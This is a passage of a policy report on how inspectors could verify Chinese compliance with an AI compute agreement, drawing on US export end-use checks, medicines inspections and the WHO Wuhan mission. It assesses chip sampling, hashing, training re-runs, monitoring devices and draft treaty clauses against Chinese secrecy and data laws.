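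Chinese officials could send audit working papers to Hong Kong, where American staff read them without visiting the mainland. They could also send compute logs there, subject to the data export rules, which treat Hong Kong as outside the border. But racks of chips have to stay where they are, so inspectors could not count them from Hong Kong.

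## Export checks, medicines inspections and the WHO mission

Foreign officials also inspect sites in China under much looser arrangements than the chemical weapons treaty or the audit agreement. American officers check how Chinese companies use certain American exports, and medicines regulators visit factories that supply their countries. In early 2021 a team convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) went to Wuhan to study the origins of Covid-19. The export checks are the most similar to counting AI chips, because an officer visits a Chinese company to look for particular pieces of equipment.

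### American checks on exported goods

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, makes these visits, known as end-use checks. Some take place before an export, to find out whether the buyer is genuine, and others, called post-shipment verifications, take place afterwards. According to a 2008 report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, officers on the later visits must inspect the goods or the records of what happened to them, make sure the goods are at the right site, and confirm that the buyer is using them as the export licence requires.

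If BIS licensed the export of 500 chips to a data centre in Hangzhou, an officer could compare their serial numbers with the export papers, much as an AI inspector would check a chip inventory. But the papers would cover only that shipment, so they would not list another 2,000 chips smuggled into the same building.

#### The 2004 understanding

The export checks in China began after President Bill Clinton visited Beijing in June 1998. In 2000 the Commerce Department announced the hundredth check as a sign of good cooperation. But a later American account, USINFO's *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004), reported that China had frustrated American teams for years before the Commerce Department and China's Ministry of Commerce reached an understanding in April 2004.

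The official American summary, *The U.S.-China JCCT* (2004), mentions procedures for visits and a way to consult about problems, but gives no details. GAO describes the agreement as classified. Outsiders therefore cannot check who must accompany the American officer or how much notice the Chinese ministry receives.

In October 2004 Kenneth Juster, who ran BIS, told reporters that visits were going ahead without "any resistance" and had found no misuse of goods. He said China could benefit because the United States could license exports more flexibly to countries that allowed checks, but not to those that obstructed them.

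A new dispute began in 2007, when BIS let trusted Chinese companies import goods such as chip-making equipment without individual licences if they accepted on-site reviews. That October, China's Ministry of Commerce barred Chinese organisations from hosting foreign governments for interviews or investigations about export controls without its permission. It also asked BIS not to approve more trusted companies until the two sides had agreed on terms for the reviews. BIS requested one review under the 2004 understanding, but the two sides postponed it.

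GAO reports that they reached a new agreement in January 2009. BIS approved another Chinese company that April, according to the US-China Business Council's *The Struggles of Shipping Dual-Use Goods to China*. The first trusted companies had promised to admit American officials, but could not do so without the ministry's permission. An AI company that agreed to a chip count could be in the same position. The count would not strictly be an export control investigation, but the ministry might treat it as one because serial numbers can reveal smuggling.

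#### The listing rule of October 2022

By October 2022, China had not allowed a check for more than two years, according to BIS officials. BIS then made the consequences of refusal much worse for the companies it wanted to visit. It places companies whose reliability it cannot confirm on its Unverified List, and it restricts exports more severely to companies on its Entity List.

Under the new policy, BIS would add a company to the Unverified List if it could not complete a check within 60 days of requesting one. If the host government's lack of cooperation prevented the check for another 60 days, BIS would start the process of moving the company to the stricter Entity List (Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*). A chipmaker that BIS asked to visit on 1 March could face that process by the end of June, even if it had wanted to admit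 the officer. Companies therefore had a strong reason to press their own governments for permission.

About a month later, listed companies were already contacting American officials to arrange checks, and a BIS official was due in Wuhan, according to Pan, a South China Morning Post reporter. On 6 December the head of BIS, Alan Estevez, said he was seeing "better behavior" (Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022)). BIS had completed more than 90 checks by the following June (Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Sees Surge in Completed End-Use Checks in China* (2023)) and over 130 in the policy's first year (Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024)).

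The threat of listing almost certainly mattered, because cooperation improved before China lifted most of its Covid restrictions in December 2022. Those restrictions may still explain some of the earlier delay, and their removal probably made later visits easier.

Companies could also benefit from a successful check. In August 2023 BIS removed 33 entities from the Unverified List after checking them. China's Ministry of Commerce welcomed the decision as good for normal trade, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Applauds US Decision to Drop Companies From Unverified List* (2023).

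American officers still faced limits under the policy. In a report summarised by the American law firm Baker McKenzie, the chairman of a House committee complained that China allowed only one full-time US export control officer in the country and that every check needed Chinese consent. The chairman wanted the Commerce Department to renegotiate the terms or restrict exports further. If one officer made most of the 130 checks, that would be about one every two working days, which leaves little time to examine a large data centre.

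#### Missed and late checks

The most detailed public figures come from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026). They cover post-shipment checks that BIS approved for China and Hong Kong:

| Fiscal year | Checks approved |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 84 |
| 2021 | 84 |
| 2022 | 62 |
| 2023 | 238 |
| 2024 | 174 |

These figures are consistent with BIS's claim that China allowed no checks for two years, because they include Hong Kong and count approvals rather than completed visits. They total 642 checks on more than nine million exports, or about one check per 14,600 exports.

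BIS never carried out 23 of the 642 checks. It failed to close another 76 on time, and half of those stayed open for more than a year. The inspector general blamed poor supervision at BIS, not Chinese obstruction. A BIS supervisor said the bureau's software could not send staff reminders about overdue checks, so managers had to look through the records one by one. In 13 cases, staff had not added Chinese parties with unsatisfactory results to a watch list.

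BIS accepted the inspector general's recommendations but denied that its enforcement was inadequate, pointing out that checks are only one part of that work. Still, an AI inspectorate with similar supervision could miss a violation even if China always admitted its inspectors.

#### Have the checks covered AI chips?

Public accounts do not show whether American officers checked any AI chips in China in 2025 or 2026. The US government allowed controlled sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, in January 2026. But in July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that "very few" had reached China, according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Officers would have had few H200s to check, though Nvidia had lawfully sold weaker AI chips to China before then.

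The January rule relies partly on testing outside China, which needs no Chinese permission. It requires an independent tester in the United States to verify the chips' performance and security before export (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). But these tests cannot show where a chip ends up.

The H200 licences also require sellers to identify the users and prevent unauthorised remote access. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls this "structurally very difficult" to verify inside China, because buyers can redirect chips after import and hide behind shell companies. Even an officer who found all 500 chips in place in Hangzhou could miss that a military laboratory was renting them over the internet. The officer would need the compute log to find that out.

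At a hearing in February 2026, David Peters, BIS's head of enforcement, confirmed that smugglers were diverting AI chips. When lawmakers asked about delays in China, he said he had "not yet seen evidence" of long blockages. Lokmat Times' *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China’s military push* (2026) also quotes a congresswoman who said BIS had only 11 officers doing checks overseas. BIS would find it hard to cover China with so few officers, even if China cooperated fully.

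### Medicines inspectors in Chinese factories

Medicines inspections depend mainly on the importing country's law. A European or American regulator cannot force a Chinese factory to admit its inspectors, but it can keep the factory's products out of its market. Under US law, a drug counts as adulterated if its manufacturer delays, limits or refuses an inspection, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can stop it at the border. Chinese factories that supply the European Union need a certificate from European inspectors confirming that production meets EU standards, according to Euronews (2024).

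The FDA almost always inspects factories in the United States unannounced. It has traditionally given foreign factories up to 12 weeks' notice, far more than the 120 hours the chemical weapons treaty requires for most industrial plants. In May 2025 the FDA said it would make more unannounced visits abroad.

#### Why German inspectors stayed at home

An inspection can fail without the Chinese authorities refusing it, because foreign inspectors may be unwilling to travel. According to ECA Academy's *Counter-Espionage Law*, the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported in April 2024 that German inspectors had partly suspended visits to China because its espionage laws, widened the year before, were too vague. ECA Academy's *China tightens Counterespionage Law* adds that some European inspectorates had unofficially stopped visits and that individual inspectors had declined to go for personal reasons.

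Germany leaves these inspections to its state governments. A pharmaceutical industry association said in August that four states had suspended routine visits, according to The Pharma Letter's *Germany fears drug shortages due to new Chinese spying laws* (2024). pharmaphorum's *Navigating new risks* puts the number at three. Dorothee Brakmann, who heads another German industry association, said that inspectors, who take notes and collect data inside companies, feared reprisals or arrest.

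Up to then, the Chinese authorities had not arrested any Western medicines inspector for spying, according to Pharmaceutical Technology. Inspectors' fear was understandable even if the risk was small, because they had seen what happened to the Astellas executive, who worked in their own industry.

The timing was bad for Germany because most of the certificates that regulators had extended during the pandemic were due to expire at the end of 2024. CPHI Online reported a backlog of inspections and noted that China is one of the largest makers of antibiotics. If inspectors stayed away, Chinese factories could lose sales and Germany could run short of medicines.

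German drug companies asked Berlin to confirm that the espionage law would not affect inspectors' work. *New State Secrets and Data Security laws*, a blog post by Qualifyze, which sells audits, mentions hopes for a letter of intent expressly excluding medicines inspections from the espionage rules. Public accounts do not make clear whether Beijing gave this assurance. A letter from a Chinese health regulator would have helped only if the Ministry of State Security had agreed to respect it.

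Baker McKenzie's *Increasing FDA inspections and enforcement in China* describes a significant rise in FDA inspections of Chinese factories in the 2024 fiscal year, while the same espionage law was in force, so the law did not make inspections impossible. The FDA has an office at the US embassy in Beijing, which may have made its staff feel safer than a German state official travelling alone.

### The WHO mission to Wuhan

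The WHO team that visited Wuhan in January and February 2021 had no right to demand anything. The WHO's member states had asked it to help find the source of the COVID-19 virus, and China had agreed to a joint study with 17 Chinese and 17 international experts. The two sides planned the visits together.

The most serious dispute was about the first known patients. Dominic Dwyer, an Australian member of the team, said it had asked for raw data on 174 cases from December 2019 but received only a summary (Reuters, carried by Business Recorder, 2021). The team wanted "line listings", which give each patient's answers to investigators' questions and how the investigators interpreted them. A summary could show that half the patients had visited the same market, for example, but not whether anyone had asked the other half about it.

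Chinese officials cited patient privacy. Liang Wannian, who led the Chinese experts, said that March that Chinese law barred some data from being taken away or photographed, but that both sides had examined the data together in Wuhan. The arrangement he described was close to view-only review, but the WHO team lacked the American audit inspectors' right to keep evidence, so it could not reanalyse the data at home.

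As Dwyer pointed out, line listings normally leave out patients' names, so the privacy argument is not very convincing. China was able to withhold sensitive records from foreign experts even before the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, which an AI inspector would face today, came into force.

Members of the team disagreed about how obstructive their hosts had been. The China Project's *WHO in Wuhan* cites a New York Times report that arguments over patient records sometimes turned into shouting. Peter Daszak, who led the team's work on animals, said he had found trust and openness and had received important new data. His organisation had funded research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, so he was not a neutral witness. But he and Dwyer were also working on different subjects, and China may have been more open about animals than about patients.

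In July 2021 the WHO proposed a second phase that would include audits of laboratories in the area where the first cases appeared. China rejected this within days. Zeng Yixin, a deputy health minister, said the plan showed disrespect for common sense and arrogance towards science. The WHO set up a new advisory group instead, and the proposed audits never took place. At the start of 2025 the WHO was still asking China to release its data, according to Radio Free Asia's *WHO calls on China to release all data on COVID-19 origins* (2025). That June the advisory group reported that China had still not supplied hundreds of early viral sequences or information about the laboratories' work and safety.

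### Why access differed

| | Export checks | Medicines inspections | WHO mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| What China gained from access | American technology | Medicine exports | A chance to appear open |
| Cost of refusal | Trade restrictions on the company | Loss of a foreign market for the factory | Criticism |
| Who chose the site | BIS chose the shipment; China had to consent | The foreign regulator | China and the WHO together |
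| Could the data embarrass the state? | Yes, if the armed forces had the goods | Rarely | Yes, if officials had hidden early cases |

The WHO mission asked very embarrassing questions, and China faced almost no penalty for refusing to answer them, so it is unclear whether the embarrassment or the lack of a penalty mattered more. The export checks help to separate the two. They could also have embarrassed Beijing, by revealing that a civilian company had passed American equipment to the armed forces, but China resumed them once its companies faced a penalty. Exposure of a hidden training run would be at least as embarrassing, so an AI agreement would also need a strong penalty for refusing inspections.

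The listing rule would be hard to copy for AI. It worked because the companies still had American supplies to lose. Zhipu is already on the Entity List, so BIS could not threaten to list it for refusing a chip count. The threat would work better against a cloud company that still bought American equipment, but that company might not be the one hiding a training run.

An agreement would also have to deal with inspectors who refuse to travel. The other side could accuse China of a breach if it turned inspectors away, but if American inspectors stayed home because they feared arrest, China could truthfully say that it had refused nobody, even though no one had counted the chips.

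## Inspection methods that would reveal less

An inspection that reveals less should need fewer Chinese approvals and put inspectors at less risk when they take the results home. Researchers have proposed several ways to check compliance with an AI agreement while keeping most of the evidence hidden. Some are ready to use, while others exist only as designs. Nearly all would still fall under at least one Chinese law.

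| Method | Readiness | What it would miss | Chinese rules it could still touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random chip checks | Ready | Chips that are not on the list | Data rules, because a sample shows the share of Chinese-made chips |
| Hashes of weights and logs | Ready, though a hash may not come from the model in use | A log that was false from the start | Few, unless the record itself is a state secret |
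| Re-running part of a training job | Needs research | Jobs the company never declared | Technology export rules and data rules |
| Sealed monitoring devices | Cameras are ready; network taps are not | Anything the device is not connected to or pointed at | Counter-Espionage Law and data export rules |
| View-only rooms | Ready | Forged records | State Secrets Law and technology export rules |
| Separate military sites | Possible now, but slow and expensive | Forbidden work at the military sites | State Secrets Law, at the military sites |
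| Satellite images | Ready | Small sites, and what any site is computing | None for the satellite; Counter-Espionage Law for helpers on the ground |

### Checking a sample of chips

Inspectors can test whether a chip inventory is accurate without seeing every chip. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests that inspectors check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips on site.

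The operator can hide the rest of the inventory with hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a public formula computes from data. The same data always give the same hash, changed data give a different one, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. Serial numbers are easy to guess, so the operator would add a secret random number to each entry before hashing it.

Suppose a site declares 50,000 chips and gives inspectors a hash of each chip's entry. The inspectors choose some entries at random, and the operator reveals only those. The inspectors confirm that the entries match their hashes, then find the chips. The operator cannot alter an entry after learning which ones the inspectors chose.

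If *p* is the share of false entries and *k* is the number of checks, the probability of finding at least one false entry is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a fraction *p* of the entries is false, the probability that *k* checks all land on true entries is (1 − *p*)^*k*. If 5% of the entries (2,500 chips) are false, 59 checks find at least one false entry with 95% probability. If 1% are false, inspectors need 299 checks for the same probability. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, apply the same formula to records of data-centre traffic. They calculate that 3,200 checks would detect false reporting of 0.1% with 96% probability.

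Inspectors would see only 0.6% of the inventory at this site. The number of checks needed hardly depends on the site's size, so 299 would work about as well for 500,000 chips. But a random sample of 299 would also let inspectors estimate the share of Chinese-made chips to within about six percentage points. Beijing's reference rules treat the domestic share of important components as important data, so an official would still need to approve the check.

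Inspectors can find false entries in an operator's list of declared chips by checking a sample. But they could check all 50,000 listed chips and learn nothing about an undeclared site. They would also miss 5,000 unlisted chips in the next hall, unless they chose racks at random and asked the operator for the entry matching each chip they found. To find hidden sites, they would need other evidence, such as chipmakers' sales records or intelligence. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the IAEA's early reliance on inspecting facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear programme.

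A serial number is also weak proof that a chip is real. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, which Avellar and Grunewald summarise, the scheme used dummy servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers to fool inspectors. A better check is to switch the chip on and have it identify itself with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. Chinese-made chips would need a similar key that American inspectors had reason to trust.

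Inspectors could check chips without entering the data centre. Avellar and Grunewald propose asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to an American embassy or similar office within 24 to 48 hours. China would be very unlikely to agree to an embassy, but it might accept a room in the same city run by an international inspectorate. The burden on operators would be small, since they already replace faulty chips. China would risk most with an unreleased Chinese chip, because someone could take it apart to study the design.

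### Hashes of weights and logs

A company could give inspectors the hash of a model that had passed a required safety test. The inspectors could later ask the company to compute the hash of the model serving its customers. If the two hashes matched, the weights would be the same, and the inspectors would never have held them. A hash does not help anyone build a model, so the technology export rules should not cover it.

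Changing a single weight changes a model's whole hash, so inspectors could not use the hash to tell a harmless update from a forbidden new round of training. Companies update their models often. A dishonest company could also hash the approved file while serving customers a different model. To rule that out, inspectors would need a trustworthy way to measure what the chips were running.

Hashes are more useful for compute logs. If a data centre deposited a hash of its log every day, it could not rewrite March's entries undetected after hearing in April that inspectors were coming. The hash would not prove that the entries were true when the operator made them.

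An official could argue that a hash is itself data, since the Data Security Law covers any record of information. The official would find it much harder to argue that leaking a hash could endanger the economy or national security. If the log were classified, a cautious operator would still ask the body that classified it before handing over the hash.

### Re-running part of a training job

A re-run would start from a copy of the weights that the company saved during training. Inspectors would load it onto a separate computer, run the declared code on the declared data for the next few steps, and compare the result with the next copy the company saved.

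*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a method by the researcher Yonadav Shavit, in which chips regularly save hashes of the weights and inspectors check the logs of a sample of chips. Shavit considered zero-knowledge proofs, which can prove a claim without revealing the data behind it, but found them too inefficient for jobs this large. He proposed instead a neutral computing cluster that both sides trust. The method still needs research and development.

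An honest company could fail a strict version of this test. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) explains that repeating a training run does not give exactly the same weights, so a mismatch between hashes does not prove that the company cheated. Small differences in how chips round and add numbers can cause a mismatch. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) avoids this problem by using hashes only to check that nobody has altered the recorded data, and by accepting recomputed numbers that fall within a small margin of the originals.

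A margin leaves some room to cheat, but the margin may shrink. Cankaya and colleagues report that running a trained model can already give exactly repeatable results on the same hardware and settings, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that makes this practical on a large scale. Training is still harder to repeat exactly, and Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool a partial re-run as an unsolved problem.

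Chinese models would probably need a trusted cluster in China because of China's technology export rules, and American models would probably need one in the United States. Inspectors should see only whether the results matched, because showing them the code could still require a licence.

Both governments would also have to trust the cluster's chips. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey that concluded no single technique can give enough assurance that a highly capable adversary has not tampered with a chip during design or manufacture.

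### Sealed monitoring devices

Cameras could monitor a site between visits. The IAEA already uses cameras in containers that reveal any tampering, and UN inspectors in Iraq installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands. Avellar and Grunewald recommend placing each camera in view of another and guarding against AI-generated video. Cameras can show whether the racks have been moved, but not what they are computing.

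*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a way to check whether a chip is busy without learning what it is doing. An auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. If a chip does not answer in time, it may be working on an undeclared job.

Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that would hash all data entering and leaving a data centre. The operator would keep the original data, and inspectors would receive only the hashes. Inspectors could later pick some hashes and have the operator send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. Light-splitting fibres would let each side watch the other's equipment, so neither would have to trust a processor made by the other.

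No one has built the device yet, though Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. A company could still leak data through the device by hiding it in the small random variations of a model's answers. In the worst case they consider, a company could smuggle about 40 megabits per second out of a site with 200,000 chips, enough to send a one-terabyte model in less than three days. The device would also miss messages sent by radio or through the power supply, and it could not detect a site where nobody had installed it.

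Scher and Thiergart describe a simpler approach that limits what a site can do. Inspectors could confirm that groups of, say, 128 chips had fast connections to each other but only a slow connection to the outside. The site could still use them to answer customers' questions, but they could not take part efficiently in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this approach would need only small changes to existing technology and no access to code. It would suit only sites that had given up large-scale training.

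Checking the slow connection would raise few problems under Chinese data law, because inspectors would examine cables and switches and read no records. A network tap would still need clearance from the Ministry of State Security, and reading its results from Washington could require a data export assessment. A device that stored its results under both sides' seals until the next visit would avoid the need for remote access.

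### China's reaction to tracking features

China's clearest public reaction to monitoring technology concerned chips. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia over "backdoor security risks" in the H20, an AI chip sold in China. In a statement quoted in TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), the regulator said that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking features. It also said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature.

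The regulator demanded an explanation and documents, citing the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Nvidia denied that its products had any back door for remote access or control, according to Qian's *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns* (2025). By 12 August, Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government or national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

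This is strong evidence that China would reject a device controlled by an American company and used to enforce American export rules, but weaker evidence about a device that both governments had designed, examined and agreed to use. Such a device would not need a remote shutdown function, which was half of the regulator's complaint. The regulator's motives are also hard to judge, because Washington had just agreed to let H20 sales resume and Beijing may have wanted companies to buy Chinese chips instead.

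American plans have since moved closer to what the regulator feared. Nvidia has developed software, Fleet Intelligence, that estimates a chip's location from how long the chip takes to exchange messages with Nvidia's servers (TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*). No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply suggests the chip is close. A slow reply proves little, because an operator can add delay. The method also cannot locate a chip in a warehouse or in transit.

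On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use the software so that the Commerce Department could audit them, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The software runs on the customer's server and sends data to a cloud service that Nvidia manages, but it is not a remote switch (聯合新聞網's *防走私！輝達加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*).

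The proposed Chip Security Act would make chipmakers track advanced chips and report suspected diversion (The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*). By 4 December, congressional leaders had cleared it for inclusion in the annual defence bill, which had yet to pass (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

The bill covers only locating chips, not disabling them. But Bill Foster, one of its sponsors, plans a stricter proposal that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Chinese officials could reasonably see that requirement as a form of remote shutdown.

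American tracking features would be a poor basis for an agreement. They would not cover Chinese-made chips, and Eastland reports that Nvidia has stopped selling its licensed H200 chips to China. China's foreign ministry describes American chip rules issued in November as "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. If Washington required Chinese companies to use tracking software, China's Ministry of Justice could try to forbid it under the April 2026 regulations.

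### View-only rooms and separate military sites

View-only review, which the audit agreement uses for restricted data, would suit compute logs. The operator could load a week's log onto a computer with no network connection. Inspectors could search it and make notes, which the host would check before they left. They would still need approval to read anything secret. View-only review would protect source code less well, because an engineer on the inspection team could remember a training method without copying any of the code.

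An agreement could let inspectors see even less by limiting the computer's output to the results of agreed queries, such as how many chip-hours went to jobs using more than 1,000 chips. Customers' names would stay hidden. In either version, a forged log would produce false results, so inspectors would want to check it against hashes deposited earlier.

Moving secret work to other data centres would prevent the gaps in the log. China could certify some data centres as free of military and classified jobs, and their operators could hardly cite state secrets to withhold entries. Many cloud companies handle both secret and ordinary work, so they would need time and spare chips to separate the two.

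To stop forbidden training runs from moving to the military sites, the agreement would need to limit computing power at sites that inspectors could not enter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about US$500,000 at 2025 prices, outside monitored facilities. Neither country's armed forces would be likely to accept a limit that low. If the limit were higher, inspectors would need some evidence of how many chips the military sites held, and that number may well be secret.

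### Satellite images

Foreign satellites can photograph Chinese data centres without China's consent, and the images can show new buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. A data centre using 5 gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear power plants supply, would be very hard to hide, and Belfield estimated that the largest training run of 2030 might need one.

Satellite images could miss a site with 5,000 chips, which might need less than 10 megawatts and could pass for an ordinary factory. They also cannot show which chips are inside a building or what those chips are doing. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods. A Chinese resident who visited a suspicious building for a foreign analyst could be at serious risk under the Counter-Espionage Law, even though the satellite operator would not be.

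### The clauses an agreement would need

None of these methods would protect an inspector or an engineer unless the agreement did so explicitly. Its main clauses could run roughly as follows:

1. Inspectors may request only the records listed in an annex, which states whether they may read, copy or receive a hash of each one. A joint commission decides within 48 hours whether to add a record that they need to explain a discrepancy.
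2. Before the first inspection, each government approves the release of every listed record under its secrecy, data, export control and espionage laws. It names one authority to settle doubts.
3. The host may examine listed equipment on arrival. After that, it may not search, copy or seize the equipment or the inspectors' notes.
4. Inspectors may leave the country at any time. The host may not ban them from leaving because of a criminal investigation or a civil claim, and the commission handles claims for damage.
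5. Neither government may punish anyone for giving inspectors a listed record or answering an approved question. Staff receive written clearance before an interview.

The closed list would protect China from open-ended requests and give a data centre manager something definite to rely on. Without the 48-hour procedure, though, a cheat would know from it exactly which records to falsify. In China, the advance approval would probably need a decision by the Standing Committee.

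For equipment, the inspectorate could bring two identical devices and let the host choose one at random to take apart. The host would learn how the device worked, and the inspectors could use the other device without fear that someone had altered it.

The fifth clause would be the hardest to enforce, because retaliation could come long after the inspection. A right to meet the same engineers again a year later would partly remedy this. If several had lost their jobs or could not attend, the inspectorate would have grounds to complain. The clause would not protect a whistleblower who revealed something not on the list, and China would probably resist any clause that did.

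### Whether less disclosure means weaker proof

Critics could object that these methods would prove very little. Inspectors can use a hash to check that a record has not changed, but not that it is true. A party could use a closed list, an exempt military site or a margin for rounding errors to hide violations. Verification also risks leaking sensitive information, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, so negotiators would be under pressure to keep reducing what inspectors may see.

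The sampling example answers part of this objection, because inspectors who saw 299 of the 50,000 entries would have strong evidence about the whole list and would learn little more from the rest. Hashes also allow disclosure in stages. If a sample turned up a false entry, inspectors could demand more of the original records and confirm that nobody had changed them in the meantime.

More physical access could make up for some of the weakness, as Scher and Thiergart argue. Inspectors who cannot yet trust a network tap could visit more often and inspect the cables themselves. This approach fits Chinese data law fairly well, because inspectors can count chips in a room without sending any data abroad. It is harder to reconcile with the secrecy and counter-espionage laws, since more visits give inspectors more chances to see something unapproved.

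Combining methods would also help. If three independent methods each had a 50% chance of missing a forbidden run, the run would have a one in eight chance of escaping all three. But the methods might not be independent, because a government that controlled the building could interfere with the cameras, the log and the staff all at once.

At declared sites, inspectors could get good proof of the chip count while learning little else, and may eventually get fairly good proof of what the chips did. The objection is much stronger for undeclared sites, because hashes and trusted clusters cannot reveal a building that nobody has declared. Finding one would take supply records, intelligence and people willing to talk, the sources that Chinese law restricts most severely.
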